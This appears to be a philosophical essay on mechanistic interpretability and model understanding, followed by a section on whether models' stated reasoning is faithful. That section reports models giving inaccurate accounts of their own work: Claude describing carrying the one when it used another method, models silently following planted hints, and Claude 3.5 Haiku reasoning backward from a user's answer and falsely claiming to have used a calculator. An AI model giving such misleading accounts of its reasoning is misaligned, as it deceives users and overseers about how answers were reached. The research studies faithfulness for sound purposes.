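The layers of a neural network consist of simple units whose activity depends on the text. Single units are hard to interpret because each usually responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a pattern of activity across many units that corresponds to one thing or property.

Most researchers think of a feature as a direction. If a layer had only two units, with activities of 3 and 4, we could plot its state as the point (3, 4). Suppose that the direction (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to heat. The strength of the heat feature would then be

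$$3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5.$$

Real layers have thousands of units and can have even more features, because the directions that represent the features don't have to be at right angles. As a result, a strong feature also slightly activates others that point in similar directions. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very long list. They look at which texts activate each pattern most strongly.

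Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the best-known result of this method. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages, to descriptions that didn't name it, and to pictures. To test whether the feature was for bridges or famous landmarks in general, the researchers checked what else activated it. Similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco activated it weakly, and only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it fully.

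This is still only a correlation. The fuel light in a car reliably comes on when the tank is nearly empty, but taking out the bulb doesn't change how far the car can go. In the same way, a researcher may find information in a network's activity that the network never uses.

Templeton and colleagues therefore set the feature to ten times its highest normal level. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually said it had none. With the feature raised, it said it was the Golden Gate Bridge, and it brought other conversations back to the bridge too. If the feature were like the fuel light, raising it would not have changed Claude's answers.

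The experiment shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not how much the model's ordinary answers about the bridge depend on it, because setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum puts the model in a very unnatural state. Turning a feature off, or swapping it for a similar one at a normal level, is a better test. There is also some doubt about whether sparse autoencoders find features that the network itself uses. Beckmann and Queloz cite work by Heap and colleagues (2025), who found interpretable features in transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. This is another reason to rely on interventions rather than on how sensible a feature looks.

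### The capital of the state containing Dallas

A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a computation. Suppose a story introduces a character called Tobias Quill and later repeats "Tobias". Many models can complete the name using a circuit called an induction head, even if the name never occurred in their training text. When "Quill" first appears, one attention step marks it as the word that came after "Tobias". When "Tobias" appears again, a later attention step finds the word with that mark and makes it more probable as the next word.

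The same circuit can complete a string of random tokens, so it doesn't rely on a stored link between "Tobias" and "Quill". In Shea's terms, its steps work the same way for any content. But it only copies, and Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as grasping a principle.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a circuit that does more. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it added "Austin". It could have done so because "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" often occur close together in text, or because it worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

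The researchers found both routes. Some of the influence ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". But "Dallas" also activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model completed the same sentence with "Sacramento".

This swap is more informative than forcing up the bridge feature, because it changed the answer to the capital of the new state. A link from "Dallas" to "Austin" alone would not explain why the model named the capital of California. The result also resembles Uma's case in Evans's tiny language. When someone corrected her about "a", her understanding of every sentence containing it changed accordingly.

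A critic could say that the model has only replaced one association with two. "Dallas" leads to Texas, and Texas together with "capital" leads to Austin. That may be right about each link, since nobody can deduce the capital of Texas. The arrangement is still more useful than a stored answer for every city, because the model can use one fact about Texas to answer questions about Dallas, Houston and El Paso. But recalling two facts in turn is a modest achievement, and a person could do it without understanding anything about Texas.

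Some of the model's answers may not have such a clear structure. The researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also relies on a simplified substitute for parts of the model, so they checked their conclusions by intervening in the real model.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The Dallas circuit combines stored facts, whereas the network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* stopped relying on them. It was a small one-layer transformer whose only task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which leaves 13. We do the same with 12 when we say that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

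There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums of this kind. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the test sums, like the pupil who memorised the multiplication table. Its accuracy on the test sums changed little over thousands of passes through the training sums, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

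The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. If 113 steps make a full turn, 55 steps are about 175.2° and 71 steps are about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 13 steps (41.4°). The remainder needs no separate calculation, because a full turn ends where it started.

The network can't turn a physical dial, so it uses sines and cosines, which give the position of a point on a circle. Call the numbers $a$ and $b$, and let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. The network first converts $a$ and $b$ into $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$. It then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

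$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

This gives the position of the sum on the circle. The network must still turn the position into an answer, so it compares it with the position of every possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, that happens only if $a+b-c$ is a multiple of 113, which makes $c$ the right answer.

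One frequency would be enough if the network were perfectly precise. But with $k = 1$, the wrong answer 14 would get 0.998 for 55 + 71, almost as much as the right answer, 13. The network avoids near-ties by adding the cosines for five frequencies. The table shows what each frequency contributes for the right answer and two wrong ones, with all five weighted equally.

| Frequency $k$ | $c = 13$ | $c = 14$ | $c = 21$ |
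|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

Frequency 14 alone gives 21 and 13 nearly the same value, but frequencies 35 and 52 give 21 a much lower one. Only the right answer gets the highest possible value from all five frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. A formula made up of these five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, the network's error became much larger, and when they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70%. Removing the corresponding directions from the network's middle layer raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than the error of $\ln 113$, or about 4.73, that it would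 get by giving all 113 answers an equal chance.

### From stored sums to a principle

Nanda and colleagues also measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training, which showed what happened before the late jump in accuracy. For the first 1,400 passes, the network just memorised sums. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its answers to the training sums depended increasingly on the five frequencies, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low. After that, it lost the memorised sums and its accuracy on new ones rose sharply.

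The memorised sums disappeared because of weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero throughout training. Storing thousands of separate sums requires larger weights than the method with circles, so once the network had learned the method, weight decay removed the sums. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never generalised.

The network seems to have replaced stored pairs with a principle. The same few calculations now produced every answer, including those to about 8,900 sums it had not been trained on. Nobody had specified that the inputs were numbers, or that 56 comes after 55. The history also supports distinguishing the origin of an ability from the process that now produces answers. The network began by memorizing, and for some 8,000 passes anyone who looked only at its answers to new sums would have missed most of its progress.

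But the study shows only that training a transformer can have this result, not that it usually does. The network had one task and was trained thousands of times on nearly a third of all possible cases. A language model is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible sentences and has many other things to learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for this one task, different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms.

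According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer that learns multiplication modulo a prime number uses a similar method. It converts the multiplication to addition, and can then use circles again. For example, modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6, with $3^2 = 2$ and $3^3 = 6$. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives the same result, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

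Earlier researchers thought that such networks used a less orderly method because they had looked for patterns in the order of the numbers themselves, when the pattern is in the order of the exponents. So when researchers fail to find structure in a network, they may have looked for the wrong kind. We should therefore be cautious about negative results, without assuming that every network has a hidden principle.

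### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text seem to do it less neatly. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates that the sum is about 92. Other parts work out the final digits, including one that gives only the last digit, 5. The model combines these results to get 95. When it is asked how it did the sum, however, its explanation describes carrying the one.

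This works because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, a last digit of 5 means the answer is 95. We would expect such a system to be off by ten when its estimate is too vague, which would be a strange mistake for someone simply guessing.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin and colleagues, 2024) reports similar findings from other language models. Nikankin and colleagues used interventions to find the units that mattered for simple arithmetic, then looked at what activated each one. Many responded to a narrow pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made answers that fitted the pattern more probable. A large collection of these rules of thumb accounted for most of the models' correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues found no single procedure for the whole calculation and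 concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics".

This makes it harder to claim that language models do arithmetic as the second pupil does. A method that depends on ranges may fail on longer numbers, while hers still works. Still, the rules are less arbitrary than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. Working out the last digit separately is the first step in column addition, and it is also addition modulo 10, which some language models appear to carry out with waves like those in the small network. People learning column addition also have to memorise the sums of single digits. The important difference is that a pupil follows one procedure to combine these pieces, while the model seems to add up many partial answers and pick whichever total is highest.

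### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make excellent predictions without finding the principle that its designers hoped for. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravity that applies to much else. In modern notation, the force between a planet of mass $m_1$ and a star of mass $m_2$ at distance $r$ is

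$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $G$ is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer would make the same advance. They simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict where the planets would be next. For solar systems that were not in its training data, the network scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction.

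Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet instead of its next position. A network that already used Newton's law should need only a few examples. They supplied 1% of the true forces for our solar system, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, they trained the network on forces from about 9,000 solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions for other systems. Searches on five samples gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's, and three left out distance altogether. When they ran the search on the predictions of a very simple program that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

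A planet's path around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, so the network couldn't have worked out the force from the path alone. To make the comparison fairer, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct forces from each system in the larger test. The masses within a system don't change, so a network that knew how force depends on distance could have calculated the other forces.

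I would conclude only that whatever the network had learned about orbits didn't help it much with forces. The five formulas don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because the search always returns some formula, even if the predictions follow no simple rule.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly covered Newton's law. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and a number for ten of those moments, and asked it to supply the missing numbers. The numbers were forces, but the prompt didn't say so. Most of the results were poor. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the test covered only five solar systems and the models are now out of date. But it suggests that being able to state a law is different from recognising when to use it, as the Potemkin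 study also found for definitions.

### Kepler's method and Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton*, a follow-up by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), investigated why the orbit network had failed. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token, so the network started training with no information that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. It later learned roughly how the intervals were ordered, but a circular orbit still looked like a fuzzy cloud in its internal vectors. Because the network couldn't measure distances accurately, it had little chance of finding a law about distance.

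Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many earlier positions the networks could use. Those that could use 100 did not learn Newton's method. The ellipse's length and width could be read from their internal activity almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.998 out of 1, but the force could be read less accurately, at about 0.9. In networks that could use only two positions, the force score was about 0.999 and the ellipse scores were about 0.9.

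Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, but they are enough for Newton's method. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position now and $\Delta t$ is a short interval, then approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, GM\,\frac{\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3},$$

where $M$ is the mass of the star. The first two terms say where the planet would be if it carried on in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the pull of the star.

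The formula also makes the result with two positions less impressive. A network that predicts the next position accurately from the last two must in effect add the right pull to straight-line motion, so something close to the force is bound to be recoverable from its activity. Liu and colleagues read the force from the network but didn't change it to see what happened, so their study can't show that the network uses the force as a separate quantity.

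The networks that fitted ellipses are more interesting for the question of understanding. They made better long-range predictions than the ones that tracked forces, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to small errors. Liu and colleagues describe fitting a curve as in effect memorising the training data, but this seems too harsh, since an ellipse is a compact description of an orbit and we don't usually say that Kepler understood nothing about the planets. His method stops working when the orbit is not an ellipse, for example when two stars pull on the same planet, so a network can find a principle and still miss the deeper one behind it.

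### Three tiers and a mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its various aspects are connected. They sort such findings into three tiers of understanding:

- *Conceptual understanding* means having a feature that connects the many ways in which one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting features to represent facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, and keeping track of facts that change.
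- *Principled understanding* means having a circuit that captures the rule behind many facts, as the network that adds on a circle does.

One example of a network tracking change comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and a move can turn over many of the other player's discs at once. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It nearly always suggested legal moves, even when they left a quarter of the possible games out of its training. They could work out what was on each square from the network's activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they changed that activity to represent one disc as white instead of black, the network suggested moves that were legal only on the altered board.

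So the network does use something like a board. But Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks, which are trained only to name legal moves, often keep only as much of the board as that task requires. When the researchers trained one to output the whole board, it got individual squares wrong, yet the board it produced often allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

They also found that learning the game first didn't make a transformer better at treating identical boards alike in small new tasks, but it did help with some larger tasks. A transformer that had learned the game could learn to identify which player had more discs with about 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that hadn't. The network's knowledge of the board is therefore useful for other purposes, but less complete than the experiment with the altered disc might suggest.

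Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models contain a "motley mix" of high-tier and low-tier mechanisms working side by side. Othello networks also use rules of thumb, such as that edge moves are more likely late in the game. The network that Li and colleagues studied seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board in the last few moves. The Dallas circuit also combines a route through Texas with a direct one.

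Merullo and colleagues (2025) found evidence of such a mixture across whole language models. They distinguished weights that matter for many texts from weights that matter only for a few. Removing the second kind made a model much worse at reciting its training text and at answering factual questions from memory, but left its logical reasoning largely intact. Recitation and reasoning therefore seem to depend on partly different weights.

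This is why it's hard to say whether a model as a whole understands. The verdict may change from one question to the next, or both mechanisms may contribute to a single answer. People also use both kinds of mechanism. The pupil who can multiply usually relies on memory, but she can work out the answer if someone challenges her. Beckmann and Queloz think that people have a distinctive ability to override such shortcuts and look for simpler explanations, and that language models have at most the beginnings of it.

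They also point out that a circuit is fixed once training ends, and ask whether models can discover a new principle while answering a question. Their test case is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. They report that models usually do worse on these than people, though the leading models now score very high on the original puzzles. But a score doesn't show whether a model found a rule or combined many partial guesses, as Claude 3.5 seems to do when it adds 36 and 59.

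### Whether structure is enough for grasping

Beckmann and Queloz claim that the circuit for adding on a circle satisfies, in functional terms, the main conditions that philosophers place on explanatory understanding. The circuit is compact, relies on true mathematical facts, and gives the right answer in new cases.

A pocket calculator also does all this, but few people would say it understands why 12 × 12 is 144. The network learned its principle in training, whereas engineers built the calculator's principle into it, but this difference doesn't show that the network understands something the calculator doesn't.

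Of the abilities Hills lists, the small network can draw a conclusion from new numbers of the same kind, but it can't follow or give an explanation, or apply what it has learned to a clock with 12 hours. So although it has a principle in the sense that its answers come from one, I would not say that it understands why those answers are right.

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a version of this objection that uses climate models as an example. A climate model calculates winds and temperatures, and a scientist who knows what to look for can find jet streams in the results. Nobody concludes that the program understands jet streams. Perhaps the Othello network contains a board only in the sense that a climate model contains jet streams.

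Beckmann and Queloz reply that the Othello board is different in three ways: researchers can read it with a very simple method, its internal layout resembles a real board, and changing it changes the network's moves. The first two points show that the board is easy for us to recognise, not that the network understands it. Beckmann and Queloz also admit that they haven't checked whether the network uses the layout. The third point does show that the board affects the network's moves. But altering the winds that make up a jet stream in a climate model would change its forecast too. An intervention can therefore show that a pattern inside a system affects its output without showing that the system understands anything.

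Functionalists have a better reply. As with a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is, they can look at how many different things a state helps a system do. The winds in a climate model affect its later winds and temperatures, and that is all. In a language model, a state that tracked whether the soup was hot might affect whether it warns the user, how long it tells her to wait, and whether it suggests a plastic container for the leftovers. If she then said that the stove had been off all morning, the state should change and all this advice should change with it. A state that did all this would play much of the role that a belief about the soup plays in a cook. (Someone who agrees with Bourget or Searle would still deny that it amounted to grasping.)

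We would also want a model to follow the principle when it conflicts with a shortcut. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on syllogisms, such as "all apples are edible fruits, and all edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits". Kim and colleagues (2025) found a circuit in language models that follows the logical form of these arguments regardless of their subject. But models are less likely to accept an equally valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as the claim that apples are a kind of institution. In those cases, other mechanisms respond to the content and can overwhelm the circuit. People make the same mistake, although many can correct it when asked to consider only whether the conclusion follows.

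## Whether a model's stated reasons explain its answers

A user asks a language model, "91 isn't prime, is it?" The model replies, "No, because 91 is 7 × 13." The reason is good, and the user can check it in seconds, but it may have had nothing to do with the answer. There are three possibilities:

1. The stated reason produced the answer. The network had the product 7 × 13 available, and this led to "no".
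2. Another good reason produced it. Perhaps the network split 91 into 70 and 21, which are both multiples of 7, and the product came in only when the model had to write an explanation.
3. A cue that has no bearing on the truth produced it. Questions that end in "is it?" usually get the answer no, so the model might have said the same about 97, which is prime.

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning faithful to the degree that it matches what produced the answer. Stated reasoning can therefore be unfaithful even when the reason it gives is true and relevant.

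A model's stated reason can help produce its answer only if the model writes the reason first, as it does in a chain of thought, which becomes part of the model's input. An explanation written after the answer can only describe what produced it.

### Carrying the one

In the best-known case of an unfaithful explanation, the model gave the explanation after its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it wrote "95". When they asked how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

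The network had in fact combined its rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues first traced this method on the bare sum. They then found the same features active in the conversation, so asking in words hadn't made the model switch to carrying.

Here the network had a good reason for its answer other than the one it stated, since the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer, 95. Its explanation was partly right, because it did use the memorised fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the researchers found no sign that it carried the 1.

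Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why the model's explanation of how it did sums differed from the method it used. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written. It had to learn to do sums in a single pass without any such guide, and training produced a different method.

The pupil who can multiply might do something similar. She usually says "144" from memory, but may describe the calculation if her teacher asks how she got it. We wouldn't accuse her of lying, because "How did you get that?" can mean either "How did you reach the answer?" or "What justifies it?" Claude's explanation justifies its answer well but doesn't accurately describe how the model reached it. This does no harm if a user only wants to know whether 95 is right, but it misleads a user deciding whether to trust the model with twelve-digit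 numbers, because carrying works for numbers of any length and the model's own method may not.

### Hints planted in the question

Tracing a network's calculations is slow, so most researchers use a simpler test. They ask a model a question with and without a hint and see whether the answer changes to the one the hint suggests. If it does, the hint probably caused the change, whatever reasons appear in the chain of thought. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) explains that the hints should point to wrong answers because a model may give the right answer without relying on the hint.

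Miles Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right option was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on a new question and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. According to the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the experiment refutes the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

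Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two models that had such training, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Their main result, as reported in *Lie to Me* (Young 2026), was that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Training that rewarded correct answers raised these rates a little, but they soon levelled off.

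Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint. It did in 69.7% of cases overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also depended on the hint:

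| What the prompt said about the wrong option | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 53.9% |
| A tag lists it as the answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic marking system expects it | 77.7% |
| Someone found it by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its rate in the earlier study. Young gives three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since, and the judge may have used a looser standard. We therefore can't treat the higher figures as progress, and no single rate describes how often models mention using hints. The leading models of 2026 may also need a different test. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 already used such hints much less often than earlier models, which leaves fewer cases to examine.

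The choice of judge made a large difference. Young also used a method that first searched the chain of thought for keywords such as "professor", and consulted other models only when it found none. This method counted models as acknowledging the professor 97.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A model can mention the professor's opinion without giving it as a reason. For example, it can report the opinion, say it will work the problem out independently, and then arrive at the professor's answer.

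The final answer may be even less informative than the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgment. The count doesn't establish that, since a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning before it. But a user who sees only the final answer will often get an argument that omits the hint that changed the answer.

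Whether a model mentions a hint can also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in a set of logic puzzles, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints because they conflict with the rest of its reasoning, while helpful ones leave no conflict to discuss.

Many of the hints planted in these experiments are good reasons that happen to mislead. A professor's opinion is a ground for believing something, and an answer key is an even better one. The boy whose house burned down had an equally good ground for blaming the wiring, because his father told him so. A model that follows such a hint without mentioning it therefore has a good reason for its answer but leaves it out of its explanation. Turpin's pattern of (A)s is a better example of a cue with no bearing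 on the question.

### When the hint works through the reasoning

A chain of thought can also leave out a hint and still help cause the answer. Suppose the hint is a professor's opinion, which makes a model more likely to write an argument for option B, and the argument then makes it choose B. The argument is a cause of the answer even if the model would not have written it without the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a statistical method that separates direct effects from indirect ones, and found evidence that unmentioned hints can change the answer through the written reasoning. They argue that hint tests mistake incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones, since no short text could list everything that influenced a large network. For some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests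 of faithfulness. When models could generate more reasoning, they mentioned the hint much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

An explanation can fairly leave out minor influences, but that excuse is less convincing here because the experimenters counted only hints that had changed the answer. If a judge would have ruled the other way without a phone call from the mayor, we would expect her to mention the call, even if the reasons in her written opinion did persuade her.

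Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from the user's answer. They gave it a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine on its own. They found that it divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (with the angle in radians, it is about 0.755). It then multiplied 0.8 by 5 to get 4. When they changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one.

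The student with the pendulum could calculate the time from the length or the length from the time, but it mattered which one she had measured. Here the model derived the 0.8 from the 4 but wrote as if it had derived the 4 from the 0.8. Its arithmetic was correct, but the calculation gave the user no support for the 4 beyond what he had told the model.

On an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root of 64 and kept its answer whatever the user suggested. Without a hint, it claimed to have used a calculator for the difficult cosine, though it didn't have one. The researchers saw no trace of a calculation and concluded that it was probably guessing, though their method can miss things. The same model can therefore write faithful reasoning for one problem and made-up reasoning for another.

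### Changing a step to see what follows

If written reasoning produces an answer, changing the reasoning should change the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on problems a model had already solved correctly. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. For example, if the model had written that three boxes hold 18 eggs, they might change 18 to 48. A model that relies on the step will get a wrong total.

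An altered step in its stated reasoning rarely led Google's small model Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer on easy problems. This happened in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, compared with 22.3% on general knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The comparison is imperfect because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics and whole sentences elsewhere. But when they altered numbers in some of the harder arithmetic problems, the rate was 64.5%, so the kind of alteration doesn't explain the difference.

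We would expect the same of someone using scratch paper. A person who can see the answer to an easy sum ignores a slip in her notes, but on a long sum she has to rely on what she wrote. The result also fits the earlier finding that models with a chain of thought solve problems they can't solve in a single pass. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* recommends thinking of the chain as a tool like scratch paper rather than as the model's account of its reasoning.

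Still, the test can make a model look less dependent on its reasoning than it is. Jia and Mu count a chain as not determining the answer if the model recovers from the altered step. But sometimes the model recovers by pointing out the mistake, which means it hasn't ignored the chain. We can't tell from their data how common this is, because the share of recoveries that looked like silent bypassing ranged from 4% to 89% depending on how they instructed the model that judged the recoveries.

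Deleting a step instead of altering it has a different weakness, because a model that reaches its answer by several routes will seem not to need any of them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. Its deletion tests found that 91% of DeepSeek-R1's steps were necessary on school mathematics, compared with only 37% of steps in a test of a MiniMax model.

A third experiment changes the network's internal activity and leaves the text as it was. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, wrote puzzles with invented names, such as finding the keeper of the owner of Blick. The model had to write each intermediate name before the answer. They then changed one fact in the puzzle, recorded the network's activity as it wrote the changed step, and inserted that activity at the same point in the original run. They counted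 a success only if the final answer changed to the one that followed from the new fact.

In the small model Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of the steps passed. Inserting the same activity at a random place worked only 11.3% of the time, and changing the network's record of the fact in the puzzle itself worked 83% of the time, so the written steps had nearly as much influence as they could have. The result also rules out the suggestion that a chain of thought helps only by giving the network more time to compute, because in that case changing the content of a step wouldn't lead to one particular new answer.

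When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited the text of the same steps, 88.2% of the answers changed as predicted, so editing text seems to exaggerate how much a model relies on its reasoning. The exaggeration was greatest on the easiest puzzles.

Harder problems don't always make a model rely more on its reasoning. In the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the share of steps that passed fell from 68.4% in two-step puzzles to 29.7% in six-step puzzles. The puzzles were artificial and the models were instructed to write out every step, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary use. But *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) also found a strong effect in two much larger models. It used 46 questions for which the answers nearly always included a certain item. After the experimenters inserted a hint into DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the item typically appeared in only 10 to 40% of its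 answers, and Qwen3-235B was even more sensitive.

Together, these results show that written reasoning is not always made up after the answer is settled, but they don't show that it is a complete account. A model could need every line of its argument for option B to reach that answer, yet have started the argument only because of the professor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, therefore recommend checking a chain of thought by other means before treating it as an explanation, while continuing to use it for communication. That seems right, and the experiments suggest that the check matters most when the problem is easy or the prompt contains someone else's answer.

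### Stockings, detergent and earrings

People also give reasons that didn't produce their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The share choosing each pair rose from left to right: 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

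In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words, and some students' lists included the pair "ocean" and "moon". When later asked to name a detergent, these students were about twice as likely as the others to say "Tide". They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Both statements may have been true, but neither accounts for the difference between the groups.

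In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about 26% of the swaps, a failure that Johansson and Hall call choice blindness. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the woman they had rejected had, such as earrings.

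The earrings can't have produced the original choice, though the participant may have had another good reason for it. The choice of stockings looks more like the result of an irrelevant cue, the pair's position, but position may have influenced the choice through a judgement about quality. If the shoppers worked from left to right and each pair seemed at least as good as the one before, they may have chosen the last pair because it seemed the best. The professor's hint can similarly influence an answer through an argument.

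Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard about such situations gave much the same explanations as the people in them. They concluded that we often explain our behaviour by thinking of a plausible reason for it rather than observing its cause. Anthropic similarly explains the model's claim that it carried the 1 as a description of how people usually add.

An unfaithful explanation doesn't show that a system has no reasons. If it did, the shoppers and the pupil who explains a remembered answer would have no reasons either. But the comparison with people can't show that models have reasons. It may show that people sometimes answer without having the reasons they give, which is the more natural conclusion about the shoppers' choice of stockings.

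The comparison is also uneven. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer one of four identical pairs, so they had to invent a reason or decline to answer. The models were given questions with right answers, and they gave different answers than they otherwise would have. We can't compare the rates, because nobody has given people and models the same test.

### What the answers are based on

The theories of basing differ on these cases. The table shows whether, under each theory, an answer is based on the reason the model states for it. This assumes that we can speak of what a model regards as support, which is open to dispute.

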